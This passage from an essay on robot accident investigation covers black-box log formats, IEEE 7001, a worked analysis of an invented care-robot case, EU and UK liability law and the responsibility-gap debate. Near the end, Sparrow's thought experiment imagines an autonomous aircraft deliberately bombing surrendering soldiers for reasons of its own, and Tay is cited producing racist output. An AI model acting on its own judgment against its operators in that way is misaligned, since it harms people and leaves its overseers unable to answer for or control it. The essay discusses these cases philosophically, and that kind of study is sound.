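| decC | A decision code and, if available, a reason | Which action the software selected, and why |
| wifi | Whether the robot was connected, and the signal strength | Whether it could have called for help |
| sysX | Anything the manufacturer chooses | Depends on the manufacturer |

The decision field, decC, provides the record that the Saratov dispute lacked. It contains a four-digit code followed by a short text. In the draft's example, a wheeled robot turns left to avoid something on its right, and the field reads "0020:obstacle detected". The care robot could have recorded "0007:resident refused" at 9:02, which would have ruled out the low battery as the reason at once.

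### What the draft leaves open

A manufacturer can follow the draft and leave out the decision field. The only compulsory contents of a robot data record are the time, the record's size and a checksum, so a log whose records contain nothing else would conform. Most of the sensor fields are optional with good reason, since a robot without a camera can't save pictures. That reason doesn't apply to the decision field, because any robot that selects its own actions has decisions to record. A better rule would require each field for every robot that has data to put in it.

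When a record includes the decision field, the decision appears as a code. Winfield and colleagues leave the numbering to the manufacturer or operator, so an investigator who finds "0007" would need the company's list to interpret it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) argues more generally that investigators need system documentation and change logs as well as records of events, partly to check whether a recent update introduced the problem.

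The fields also cover the controller's inputs unevenly. The draft has many fields for sensor data but none for the contents of the robot's memory, except whatever a manufacturer puts in sysX. Its only field for the program is the robot's optional version number, which in the example is the "4" of a fourth-generation NAO. If a company updated the care robot's behaviour tree the day before the incident, the standard fields wouldn't show which tree was running.

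The draft also omits the robot's position, which was on Winfield and colleagues' 2020 list for Pepper, and has no clear place to record remote control. The example log contains the text commands "Halt" and "Run", described as a user overriding the robot's autonomous operation, so the draft can record some interventions. But it has no field for who sent a command or from what device, which is the point in dispute in Urumqi.

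#### A kick between two records

The draft's suggested default is to record motor positions and short-range sensor readings once every 2 seconds. That may be often enough for an e-puck, but a humanoid can kick someone in about half a second, so the recorder could miss the whole movement.

Suppose the recorder writes every *T* seconds and a movement lasts *d* seconds. If the movement is equally likely to start at any point between two records, the chance that at least one record falls within it is

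*P* = min(1, *d*/*T*).

For the kick, *P* = 0.5/2, or 25%. Three in four such kicks would leave no motor reading, and the rest would leave a single reading of a leg in mid-air. The draft suggests taking a camera picture every 10 seconds, which gives the kick a 5% chance of being photographed.

Engineers who work on humanoids want far more than this. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* calls for recordings of sensors, behaviour state and controller variables, ideally lossless, because things can go wrong too fast for an operator to follow live.

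Storage doesn't explain the slow default. One picture every 10 seconds makes 8,640 pictures a day. At the size in the draft's example, 307,200 bytes each, that comes to

8,640 × 307,200 = 2,654,208,000 bytes,

or about 2.65 GB. The draft also stores pictures in hexadecimal, which uses two characters for every byte, so the real figure would be about 5.3 GB. This is probably too high, because 307,200 is exactly the number of pixels in a 640 by 480 image. The example seems to allow one byte per pixel, whereas a compressed JPEG, the format the draft specifies, would normally be several times smaller.

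Motor readings take much less room. In the draft's format, a record of the commanded and actual positions of 20 motors, the number in Pepper, takes about 700 bytes. One record every 2 seconds adds up to about 30 MB a day. Twenty records a second, enough to capture ten positions during a half-second kick, add up to about 1.2 GB a day, still less than half of the example's camera data. Continuous sound would take more room. A single microphone recording 16,000 samples a second at two bytes a sample produces about 2.8 GB a day before hexadecimal encoding. Recording sound also raises much harder privacy questions.

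The easiest improvement is to write a decision record as soon as the software selects a new action, instead of waiting for the next scheduled sample. The draft already treats users' commands and the robot's replies this way. A line such as "0031:kick routine started" takes a few dozen bytes and would capture an action that starts between two samples. It would help investigators tell a stored routine from a balance reflex, though it wouldn't show how the leg moved.

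#### A checksum that anyone can recompute

Each record ends with a checksum, a short number computed from its contents. If a memory fault changes a character, the number no longer matches and the investigator knows the record is damaged. The draft specifies a non-cryptographic function, which is fast and good at catching accidental changes.

A checksum doesn't stop a person who wants to alter the record. They can change "kick routine" to "balance recovery", run the same function and store the new number. A cryptographic hash function wouldn't be enough either, because anyone can run that too. The recorder would need to sign its records with a secret key that the robot's owner can't access, or regularly send its checksums to somebody outside the company. In Xiangyang, the injured girl's family would have had little reason to trust an explanation based on an unsigned log from the operator's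 employer.

The draft also contains errors that would affect anyone building from it. It gives the checksum's length as four characters in one table and eight in others, but specifies a 64-bit function, whose result takes 16 hexadecimal characters. In the example log, the "Run" command is timestamped 08:40:27, although it sits between records from 08:40:38 and 08:40:40. In a real investigation, that entry would suggest a faulty clock or tampering. Such errors are unsurprising in version 0.1, but two companies could both follow the draft faithfully and still be unable to check each other's logs.

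### What IEEE 7001 asks for investigators

The engineering body IEEE approaches the problem from the other end. Its standard 7001, on the transparency of autonomous systems, specifies what people should be able to learn about a system and leaves the data format to others. It has separate scales for users, the general public, safety certifiers, incident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, summarised the investigators' scale for robots while the standard was still a draft:

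| Level | What the robot needs |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | A device that records the situation around the robot before and during an accident, so that investigators can play it back |
| 2 | A log of sensor inputs, user commands and motor outputs, with dates and times |
| 3 | A log like that of level 2, which also follows an existing open or industry standard and includes high-level decisions |
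| 4 | The reasons for those decisions as well |
| 5 | Tools from the designers that help investigators to visualise the log |

Each level includes the ones below it. A video camera on the robot might be enough for level 1, but it would do little to resolve the Saratov dispute. Level 2 includes user commands, so it could settle much of the argument about Urumqi. The family in the care home would need level 4, because a level 3 log would record only the robot's decision to withdraw, which they already know about.

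Level 4 is also harder to reach. The drafters note that reasons are inside the control system, where an outside program can't normally reach them. The IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* cites driverless cars as a warning, because their simple event recorders showed what had gone wrong but not why.

IEEE (2022) published the final standard that March. Under the rule the drafters describe, a system complies if it reaches level 1 for at least one of the five groups. Level 1 for users is a manual that explains how the robot will behave, so a robot with a good manual and no recorder could comply. Winfield, Booth and colleagues themselves say that a bare claim of compliance would be misleading, and that the right level for each group depends on how much harm the system could do. In their worked examples, a talking teddy bear reaches level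 2 for investigators, and a vacuum cleaner for hospitals and care homes should reach level 3. The vacuum cleaner doesn't need level 4, they reason, because it has few behaviours and doesn't learn. Neither reason applies to a care robot that uses a language model.

*Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (2026) criticises IEEE 7001 for not specifying how to structure the data about each event. The criticism is correct, and the ethical black box helps address it. Level 3 of 7001 requires a log that follows an existing standard, but in 2021 the drafters knew of none for robots in general. The 2022 draft standard for the ethical black box was an attempt to supply one. 7001 and the draft would work better together, since an empty log could satisfy the draft but would fail level 2 of 7001.

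A third standard may soon matter more in Europe. According to *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026), European standards bodies held a public enquiry until 20 August 2026 on prEN 18229-1, a standard for logging by AI systems. It relates to the logging duty in the EU's AI Act, which applies to high-risk systems from 2 December 2027. The paper argues that the Act prescribes little of what most of these logs must contain. The new standard could specify more, but that would go beyond what any binding law requires.

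### From a log to a cause

Even a perfect log is only a list of times and values, so investigators need a method for interpreting it. Winfield and colleagues borrow theirs from aviation, railways and healthcare, where investigators ask what happened, why it happened and what weaknesses that reveals, and what should change so that it doesn't happen again. The last question determines how far back they trace the causes. "The robot lost its connection" may correctly explain why an incident happened, but preventing another one requires knowing why so much depended on that connection. Aviation investigators usually keep this work separate from any search for someone to blame, which is harder than it sounds.

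The work has four stages: gathering information, analysing the facts, drawing conclusions and, if necessary, putting remedies in place. For the second stage, Winfield and colleagues chose why-because analysis, a method developed by Peter Ladkin and others for accidents that involve both people and machines. It goes roughly like this:

1. The team collects witness statements, the recorder's data, physical evidence and information about the setting.
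2. It works out the facts. Witnesses can be wrong, so the team looks for physical evidence to support any causal claim that rests on their memory.
3. It lists what led to what. The list includes things that should have happened and didn't, which the method calls "unevents". An alarm that never went off is one.
4. It puts the accident at the top of a diagram, the why-because graph, and works downwards, asking at each point what brought it about.
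5. It tests the links and repeats the earlier steps where the graph has gaps.

The last step uses a counterfactual test, in which *A* is a causal factor in *B* if *B* would not have happened without *A*. The team imagines the same situation with *A* removed and as little else changed as possible, then asks whether *B* would still happen. This excludes events that merely preceded *B*. The team has to know enough about the robot to say what it would have done without *A*, so the design documents remain as important as the log.

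### Rose's fall

Winfield and colleagues try the method on their invented case of Rose, whose robot raised no alarm when she fell. She lives in a retirement complex, in a flat with sensors that track her movements. The robot fetches drinks, reminds her to take her medicine and is supposed to call for help if she falls. One day she climbs on a chair to reach a high kitchen cupboard, slips, and lies on the floor until her neighbour Barbara finds her.

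The investigators talk to Rose, Barbara, a paramedic, the manager of the complex and Michelle, the cleaner. Rose's doctor reports that she has been forgetting things more often. They learn that Rose hadn't put on her alarm bracelet that day and that after the fall she was too weak to call out loudly enough for the robot to hear her from more than two metres away. The recorder gives them 24 hours of data on where the robot and Rose were, what the robot did, and its other inputs and outputs. The data contain no trace of the fall, but they do show the dropped connections to the home hub and that the robot had asked aloud for help with them several times. Apparently Rose didn't understand what it was asking for.

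The team puts two accidents at the top of its graph: the fall and the missing alarm. It concludes that the robot didn't cause the fall, because nothing the robot did or failed to do made Rose climb on the chair. A single heading such as "robot accident" would have hidden the difference between the two, and the family might have blamed the robot for the fall or excused it for the missing alarm.

The robot could have learned of the fall in four ways:

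| Route | Why it failed |
|---|---|
| Rose calls out and the robot hears her | The robot was too far away. Without the hub, it probably didn't know where she was. |
| The robot's own sensors detect the fall | Disinfectant had almost certainly damaged them. |
| The sensors in the rooms detect the fall | Their data reach the robot through the hub, and the connection was down. |
| Rose uses her bracelet | She wasn't wearing it, and its signal also goes through the hub. |

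This looks like a system with three spare routes. But even if the robot had heard Rose or detected the fall by itself, it couldn't have passed the alarm on without the hub. Write *L* for "the link between robot and hub works" and *H*, *S*, *R* and *B* for the four routes in the table. Then

alarm = *L* and (*H* or *S* or *R* or *B*).

If *L* is false, the alarm fails regardless of what is inside the brackets. As an invented example, suppose each of the four routes works 90% of the time, independently of the others. All four would fail in only one in 10,000 falls. But if the link works 95% of the time, the alarm fails in about 5% of falls, or 500 times as often. Investigators often picture safety measures as slices of Swiss cheese, with an accident happening when the holes line up. In Rose's flat, several slices had the same hole because the routes all depended on the link.

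The counterfactual test gives a slightly different result from the team's graph. If Rose had worn her bracelet and everything else had stayed the same, no alarm would have gone out, because the link was down. By this test, the forgotten bracelet wasn't a causal factor in the second accident, and neither were the damaged sensors. The broken link was a causal factor, because the sensors in the rooms would probably have reported the fall if the link had been working.

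The other failures still belong in the graph for two reasons. First, the link failed intermittently, so it may have come back while Rose was still on the floor, and a press of the bracelet then might have got through. The recorder's timestamps could show whether the link came back. Second, investigators also want to prevent the next accident, and on a day when the link works, a missing bracelet could be what stops someone from calling for help.

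The team makes six recommendations, in this order:

1. Give the robot a second means of communication, such as a module for the mobile phone network.
2. When the connection fails, have the robot alert a maintenance engineer over that second channel and not Rose.
3. Let the home hub make emergency calls directly by landline, so that the bracelet no longer depends on the robot.
4. Make the robot's microphones more sensitive.
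5. Have the robot remind Rose every day to put on her bracelet.
6. Advise the cleaner not to use disinfectant on the robot.

The order makes sense. The first three address the shared dependence on the link between robot and hub, while the fourth and fifth improve routes that would have failed anyway with the link broken. The sixth is less convincing. Michelle disinfected the robot because the retirement complex required it for infection control, which is reasonable in a home for elderly people. It would be better to ask the manufacturer for a robot that can be cleaned without damage.

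The case also tests the claim that investigation is nearly impossible without a recorder. Without one, Rose would still have said that she forgot her bracelet, and the paramedic could still have reported how weak she was. Michelle would still have mentioned the disinfectant, and an engineer who examined the robot afterwards might have found the damaged sensors. That evidence is enough to support the last three recommendations. The first two depend heavily on the log, unless the hub happened to keep one of its own. Without a log, nobody would have known that the robot had been sending requests for help, and an intermittent fault might well have disappeared by the time anyone checked the connection. Investigators could therefore have found some of the causes without the recorder, but probably not the most important one. This suggests that investigation without a recorder is difficult rather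 than nearly impossible, which is still a strong argument for having one.

This argument rests on an invented story, though. Winfield and colleagues wrote the facts and the evidence together, so the log contains what the team needs and the cleaner remembers what she did. The log also contains Rose's and the robot's positions, which have no field in the draft standard that Winfield and colleagues published two years later. The case describes how an investigation should proceed, but only trials with real robots and witnesses can test whether one would succeed.

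### Who would investigate

For an accident like Rose's, Winfield and colleagues propose a team of five. Three would be independent: a lead investigator with experience of accidents, an expert on how people and robots interact, and an expert on robot hardware and software. The fourth would be a senior manager from the place where the accident happened, and the fifth a senior engineer from the robot's manufacturer. The team would bring in a child psychologist or a medical specialist if needed.

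The last two members of the core team have an interest in the result. In Rose's case, the manager's organisation ordered the disinfecting and the engineer's company built an alarm that depended on one connection. Winfield and colleagues include the manufacturer because somebody has to supply the logs and explain how the robot works. They note that in recent investigations of fatal crashes involving automated cars, investigators needed the manufacturers' help for the same reason. The team could get this help by questioning the engineer as a witness, without giving the company a say in the conclusions. A standard log format with a published list of decision codes would also let the independent members rely less on the engineer's reading of the data.

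Not every incident in which a robot frightens a customer needs five experts to investigate it. Most investigations in aviation and healthcare are local. Airlines and hospitals each run hundreds or thousands a year, many of them into near misses, and finish them in days or weeks. A care home could likewise run its own investigation when its robot misses a reminder and nobody is harmed, provided that the staff can read the log.

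It isn't clear whom the family should call after a serious accident. In 2020 Winfield and colleagues found no equivalent of Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch for social robots. In England a care home could report the accident to the Care Quality Commission, which regulates health and social care, or to the Health and Safety Executive, since a care home is also a workplace. Winfield and colleagues doubted that either had the expertise to investigate a robot, and recommended that such regulators set up their own investigation branches. Until they do, someone whose robot is outside these regulators' remit can only contact the manufacturer.

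European law also gives the manufacturer a central part in the investigation. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* explains that the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to investigate after a serious incident is reported. Until the provider has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect later efforts to evaluate the causes. This protects some of the evidence, at least where a robot counts as high-risk. But the company that may have caused the accident still investigates first, using a log that it designed and that it alone may be able to read.

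## The case for compensating victims without explaining the robot

An investigation like the one into Rose's fall takes experts, access to the robot and time. Meanwhile, the injured person may have medical bills and lost wages to cover. Some legal scholars think she shouldn't have to wait, and that the company that sold or ran the robot should pay because the robot hurt her, whatever its software was doing.

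David Vladeck, an American law professor, made this case for self-driving cars in *Machines Without Principals* (2014). Erdélyi and Erdélyi (2019), in *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around*, describe his proposal as essentially an insurance system run by the courts. Where nobody can establish fault, a court would infer liability from the bad outcome. A 2016 draft report for the European Parliament, summarised in *Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* (2018), recommended compulsory insurance for robots, as for cars, along with a fund for accident victims. Erdélyi and Erdélyi propose "guarantee schemes", to which the AI industry would contribute, for people whose claims would be very hard or impossible to win in court.

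### A broken wrist under three kinds of liability

Suppose a shop robot fetches a kettle for a customer. As it turns to hand her the kettle, its arm hits her and breaks her wrist, which costs her €9,000 in lost wages and treatment. One company built the robot, another supplied the language model that interprets customers' requests, and the shop operates it. She can't tell whether the camera missed her, an update made the arm faster, or an employee sent the robot down an aisle that was too narrow.

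What she has to prove depends on the kind of liability. Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues (2022), in *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI*, distinguish three:

| Kind of liability | What the customer must prove |
|---|---|
| Fault | A particular person or company was careless (or meant to hurt her), and this caused her injury |
| Defective product | The robot had a defect, she suffered an injury, and the defect caused it |
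| Strict | A risk for which the law makes the defendant answerable came true and injured her |

Under fault liability, she has a good case if the manual required two metres of clear floor and the shop allowed only one. She would hardly need to look inside the robot. If the shop followed the manual, she has to show that the maker designed, tested or updated the robot carelessly, and most of the evidence for that is in the maker's files. If everyone took reasonable care and the robot hit her anyway, she gets no compensation.

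She cannot sue the robot either, because English law gives AI no legal personality, as Mondaq's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Consults On Draft Legal Statement* explains. Liability therefore has to fall on a person or a company. Vladeck considered giving self-driving cars legal personality, with compulsory insurance. According to Fernández Llorca and colleagues, a European Commission expert group concluded in 2019 that legal personality was unnecessary, because existing people and organisations can and should answer for the harm.

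Liability for defective products doesn't depend on carelessness. A robot is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect, and a court can judge whether the swing of its arm met that standard without investigating the engineers' conduct. But the customer may still have to show that the robot caused the accident, rather than the employee's choice of aisle or her own sudden step.

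Strict liability, as used here, doesn't require a defect either. (Lawyers often call product liability strict too, because it doesn't require fault.) If the law made shops strictly liable for their robots, she would only have to prove that this shop's robot hit her and broke her wrist. She would win even if no robot could have been safer. The reasoning, which Fernández Llorca and colleagues take from Karner, Koch and Geistfeld, is that anyone allowed to use a dangerous thing for their own purposes should bear the loss when that danger causes harm. However, a legislature or court would first have to decide that shop robots count as dangerous in this sense, and countries differ widely in how far they recognise strict liability.

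### Why the companies should pay

The customer can offer her broken wrist and perhaps a witness as evidence, while the companies have the logs, the training data and the engineers. Fernández Llorca and colleagues examined cases involving cleaning robots, delivery drones and robots in education. They assumed in the victim's favour that the defendant hands over its documentation, training data and logs, and argued that even then an expert would struggle to prove fault or a defect. So even a good recorder might not win the customer her case. A learned controller is opaque and relies on statistical patterns, which needn't reflect causes, and it may behave unexpectedly in new surroundings. If it keeps learning, the robot may also behave differently by the time the expert examines it.

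The companies can also bear the cost more easily. Marks & Clerk's *Law Commission Consulting On Changes To Product Liability Law* (2026) quotes one of the original reasons for Britain's no-fault regime, that manufacturers can usually absorb losses better than consumers, or spread them through insurance and prices. If a maker has 10,000 robots in shops and they break five wrists a year, at €9,000 each, the total is €45,000, or €4.50 per robot. The maker could add that to the price almost unnoticed, while €9,000 is a lot of money for any one of the five customers.

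Strict liability would also give the maker a reason to prevent accidents that nobody can explain. If a fraction *q* of victims can prove their claims, the maker's average cost per robot per year is

*q* × €4.50.

If only one victim in five can do so, the maker pays €0.90. A padded arm that costs €2 a year and prevents all five injuries would be worth having, but a maker that considers only its own costs wouldn't fit it. It would if it had to pay every victim.

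*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) accepts that strict liability could work for AI but calls private insurance more efficient, citing the cover people already have for car accidents and medical expenses. Such insurance might well pay the customer fastest. But she would be buying protection against a machine that earns money for someone else. Unless her insurer could recover its costs from the maker, the maker would also have no financial reason to pad the arm.

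Erdélyi and Erdélyi object that strict liability would punish innovation and that it avoids the problem of foreseeability without solving it. Even under strict liability, courts generally hold people liable only for kinds of harm they could have foreseen, and some AI systems may cause harm that nobody could have foreseen. The foreseeability objection is weak for the broken wrist, because anyone can foresee that a moving arm may hit somebody. It is stronger for a robot whose conversation harms someone in a new way. A guarantee fund would help in that case, since it can pay without finding a defendant liable. But if every company contributes the same amount to the fund, a maker of dangerous robots pays no more than a maker of safe ones.

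### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU has adopted part of this view in its 2024 *Directive on liability for defective products* (*Directive 2024/2853*), which replaces rules from 1985. Its preamble describes liability without fault as the only adequate way to share the risks of modern technology fairly. Claimants must still prove a defect, but the Directive makes this much easier.

Software counts as a product, whether it runs on the robot or in the cloud, and a provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. If a defective language model caused the accident, the customer could sue the model's supplier or the robot's maker for the full amount. If the maker is outside the EU, she could also sue the importer. Free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity is exempt, but a maker that builds it into a robot can be liable for its defects.

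The test for a defect covers machines that choose their own actions. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after sale, and a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable if that behaviour causes harm. Foreseeable use includes the foreseeable behaviour of children, and a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. A sign telling children to keep back therefore wouldn't by itself protect the maker of a robot that kicks. Under the preamble, a product that relies on an internet connection may be defective if it becomes unsafe when the connection fails. Similar reasoning could apply to Rose's robot, which couldn't raise an alarm without its link to the home hub.

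Once the customer has presented enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court must order the company to disclose the relevant evidence it has, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets and can require the company to present the evidence in an understandable form, which would help with a log full of entries such as "0007".

The court then has to presume some of what she would otherwise need to prove:

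- **A defect**, if the company fails to disclose the evidence, if the robot breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the injury in ordinary use.
- **A causal link**, if the robot is defective and the injury is of a kind typically consistent with that defect.
- **Either or both**, if proof would be excessively difficult even after disclosure and she shows that what she alleges is likely.

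The company can rebut any of these presumptions. In a case about AI, the customer doesn't have to explain how the system works, or why its workings make her claim hard to prove. The preamble's example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. A robot arm that swings into a customer might also qualify, though the maker could argue that she stepped into its path.

The Directive covers psychological harm only if it is medically recognised. The preamble describes such harm as certified damage that affects the victim's general health and could require treatment. Someone who develops depression because of a companion robot might therefore have a claim, but distress alone wouldn't be enough.

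Makers also have defences. A maker escapes liability if it proves that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time couldn't have revealed the defect, although member states may exclude this defence for particular kinds of product. Makers of learned controllers are likely to use this defence, and courts will then have to reconcile it with the principle that makers are responsible for unexpected behaviour. A maker can also argue that the defect probably arose after the sale, but this defence fails if the cause was software under the maker's control or its failure to provide a necessary safety update.

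The new rules apply to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The 1985 rules still govern older robots, unless an update or continuous learning changes one so substantially that it counts as new. Each member state must also pass its own law. By June 2026 only Hungary had done so, according to Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*, and ten other states had published drafts. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reported that Austria's government still had no bill in parliament five days before the deadline.

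### Claims against the shop

The Directive makes manufacturers and others in the supply chain liable. It doesn't cover a shop that merely uses a robot, so if an employee chose the wrong aisle, the customer has to prove fault under national law.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed making such claims easier through an AI Liability Directive, which concerned fault and its causal link to harm. It would have let courts request evidence from AI providers and, under certain conditions, presume causation, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*. The European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, an official record of the proposal, notes that one parliamentary committee considered it premature and unnecessary. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) recounts that in February 2025 the Commission announced it was likely to withdraw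 the proposal, citing "no foreseeable agreement" among member states. The Commission withdrew it that October.

A year later, members of the European Parliament argued about reviving the proposal. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that a Green member compared AI to an exploding phone charger, while a centre-right member replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. The charger is a poor example for robots, since the new product rules already cover defective chargers. The customer's claim against the shop is a better reason to revive the proposal. The AI Act doesn't solve her problem either, because it aims to reduce risks in advance and leaves liability to other laws (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*).

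### Britain's proposal to split the loss

The EU Directive doesn't apply in Great Britain, where the Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers liable for defective products without proof of fault. The Law Commission, which recommends law reform in England and Wales, says on its *Product liability* project page that claimants may still face significant hurdles in proving a defect and its effects, especially in complex technical cases. In October 2026 it opened a consultation on changes that include extending the regime to software and AI systems. The consultation is due to end on 14 January 2027.

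Its boldest proposal covers exceptionally difficult cases. According to Mondaq's *Will Great Britain Follow The EU With Reform Of Product Liability Law?* (2026), the defendant would have to either accept the alleged defect, with damages starting at 50% and open to adjustment, or try to rebut a presumption of defect.

Suppose full damages would be *D*, fighting the case costs the maker *c*, and the maker has a probability *r* of rebutting the presumption. If it pays full damages whenever it loses, fighting costs it (1 − *r*)*D* + *c* on average, while accepting costs 0.5*D*. Fighting is cheaper only if

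*r* > 0.5 + *c*/*D*.

The maker would need a better than 83% chance of winning if damages were £9,000 and costs £3,000, but 60% would be enough if damages were £900,000 and costs £90,000. Makers would therefore tend to settle small claims without a detailed investigation and investigate large ones much more thoroughly. The customer might get her money quickly, but she could bear half the loss, which fits badly with the idea that the party that profits should pay. The EU's presumption is better for her because she can recover in full if the maker can't rebut it.

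### How much explanation becomes unnecessary

If shops were strictly liable for their robots, the customer could get compensation without anyone explaining why the arm swung. A similar rule would have required the park in Urumqi to pay for any injury, so the boy's compensation would not have depended on whether an employee or the software chose the kick. This is an advantage over relying on an investigation, which might never find the answer.

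The EU Directive doesn't go this far. In Xiangyang, the museum blamed the operator. If the same thing happened under the new EU rules and the robot had no defect, the family would have no claim against its maker. They would need some idea of who chose the kick to know whom to sue. But they might argue that a robot is defective if it lets a trainee kick a child by mistake, since makers have to allow for foreseeable misuse. If a court agreed, the operator's mistake wouldn't reduce the maker's liability.

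The family in the care home would have a different problem, because their robot may have worked as its designers intended. They would have to argue that people are entitled to expect a medicine robot to call a nurse after a refusal. They would also need either the log or a presumption in their favour to establish that the refusal rather than a low battery made the robot leave.

### What still has to be reconstructed

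Under all three kinds of liability, the claimant has to connect the harm to the robot. This is easy with a broken wrist and a witness, but much harder for a resident who says the robot told her she had already taken her tablets, if nobody else heard it. The EU's presumption of causation may not help her, because under the preamble, courts should base it primarily on similar cases, and a new kind of robot may not have any. In Rose's case, even strict liability would probably cover only the harm from lying on the floor without help, not the fall itself, so someone would have to work out when the robot should have raised the alarm.

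After the customer has been compensated, the companies may argue about who should bear the cost. The Directive lets a company that has paid her seek money from others liable for the same damage. The robot's maker might blame the language model, but the model's supplier isn't liable if it proves that the defect came from the robot's design or the maker's instructions. To settle this, they would want to see the text the robot sent to the model, the command that came back and what the motors then did. They may not need that reconstruction if they agree in advance, by contract, how to split such costs. A robot maker can also waive its claim against a small software supplier.

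A near miss gives nobody a claim for compensation. No one reported an injury in Saratov, so none of the three kinds of liability would have led anyone to find out why the robot went for the customer, even though the same movement could injure another customer.

Compensation law also covers some harms only partly or not at all. Under the Directive, neither an invasion of privacy nor discrimination is enough by itself for a claim, though other laws may provide one. A child who believes her toy misses her probably has no medical condition to claim for, and neither does a resident whose robot keeps ignoring her wish to be left alone. If a claim is unlikely, the manufacturer has less financial reason to find out whether a scriptwriter or a language model produced the toy's words.

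Compensating the customer also doesn't help engineers find out whether the camera, the update or the width of the aisle caused the incident. A court's decision may not help either, because a court can presume a defect without identifying it.

Liability gives makers a reason to investigate, since rebutting a presumption requires evidence of what the robot did. But a maker that expects its logs to reveal a defect may prefer not to keep any. The Directive discourages this where the law requires logging, because a court will presume that a robot without the required logging is defective.

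One successful investigation can also help other victims. The preamble allows a court to find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. Other customers with broken wrists might then not have to prove the defect again, although someone would still have to prove it in the first case.

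## Who answers for a choice the robot made

The resident's family may accept compensation for the missed dose and still want to know whether somebody is to blame. Philosophers who believe in a responsibility gap think there may be nobody to blame. Others reply that people built the robot, sold it and put it in her room, so somebody always has to answer for it.

### Matthias's robot dog

The phrase "responsibility gap" dates from 2004, when Matthias asked in *The responsibility gap* who is responsible if a robot dog injures a child. He imagines an advanced version of AIBO, Sony's robotic pet, that changes how it walks to improve its performance. Although nobody programmed it to gallop, it discovers that galloping saves battery power, and it collides with a small child while running around the family's flat.

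Matthias starts from the way we treat ordinary machines. The maker's instructions describe what a thing does in normal use, and a person who uses it accordingly takes over control of it, and responsibility too. Someone who burns his house down with a candle has only himself to blame. If the candle explodes, we blame the manufacturer, because nobody could have used the candle in a way that allowed for that. A machine that learns in use fits neither case:

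1. We can fairly hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they had enough control over it. This requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose differently.
2. A machine that keeps learning changes the rules by which it acts, so neither its maker nor its user can predict or control what it does in a particular situation.
3. So nobody has enough control over some of its actions.
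4. So we can't fairly hold anybody responsible for those actions.

The second premise is a claim about engineering. In reinforcement learning, the machine improves by trial and error, so its developers have to allow errors if they want it to learn. Matthias thinks we can't give up such machines because we need them for tasks like planetary exploration, traffic control and medical diagnosis. But a family doesn't need a robot dog that gallops. If Sony could have sold one that never learned to gallop, it chose to sell one that did, and it had full control over that choice.

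The step from the second premise to the third is also doubtful. The maker couldn't have predicted this collision, but it could have predicted that a robot free to change its gait would sometimes run fast in homes with small children, and it could have limited the speed. Matthias rejects statistical knowledge of this kind as a basis for responsibility, because knowing that a machine nearly always works well is no guarantee against a particular error. Yet we often blame people on this basis, such as a driver who speeds past a school without knowing whether any child will step out. Matthias concedes that the maker of a learning lift might be responsible for selling it without properly advertising its dangers. He calls that a different point, but it may be the main one for the parents of the injured child.

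Something like his case has happened with software. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that began to produce racist and misogynistic comments after talking to users. *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* (Coeckelbergh, 2019) cites an analysis that mainly blames the designers, the developers and those who decided to release it. Coeckelbergh isn't sure why the users who talked to Tay should be much less responsible. So there were several people to blame, and the disagreement was about how to divide the blame among them.

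Matthias's argument also applies to fewer robots than readers might assume from its fame. He says that errors in a conventional program are always the programmer's, and that people can find and fix them. Conventional programs include a stored kung-fu routine and the care robot's behaviour tree, in which somebody put the refusal branch above the branch that calls staff. A neural network whose weights stay fixed after the sale is an intermediate case, because its developers can test it beforehand, but only by trying inputs and checking the outputs. A toy that keeps adapting to one child comes closest to the robot dog.

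### Sparrow's aircraft

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, made a similar argument about weapons. He imagines an aircraft under the control of artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. It hasn't misidentified its target, and it has reasons for what it does, such as the cost of guarding prisoners. Sparrow asks whom we should try for the war crime:

1. A war can be just only if we can hold someone responsible for the deaths in it.
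2. We can't fairly blame the programmers unless they were negligent, because an autonomous machine can make choices that they neither predicted nor encouraged. It would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.
3. We can't fairly blame the commanding officer, because the officer's orders didn't determine which target the machine chose.
4. We can't hold the machine responsible, because that would require being able to punish it, and it can't suffer.
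5. So using such weapons is unethical.

Sparrow uses "autonomous" to mean that a machine acts on something like its own beliefs, desires and values, which is much more than selecting the next action without a person's help. He accepts that existing weapons weren't like this, and that using a weapon that is merely hard to predict is like firing long-range artillery. An officer who orders the firing accepts the risk that shells will land off target, and is responsible if they do. The park in Urumqi was arguably in the officer's position, because whoever decided to let a robot perform kicks among children accepted the risk that one of them would get hurt, even if nobody chose that kick.

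The first premise belongs to the ethics of war, but part of Sparrow's reason for it also applies to care homes. He says grieving relatives are entitled to know why someone died, who is responsible and what their reasons were, and a resident's family could say the same. However, Sparrow accepts that some deaths in war are accidents for which nobody is responsible, and he objects only to weapons that typically make it impossible to hold someone responsible. One freak accident in a care home would therefore not be enough to condemn its robots.

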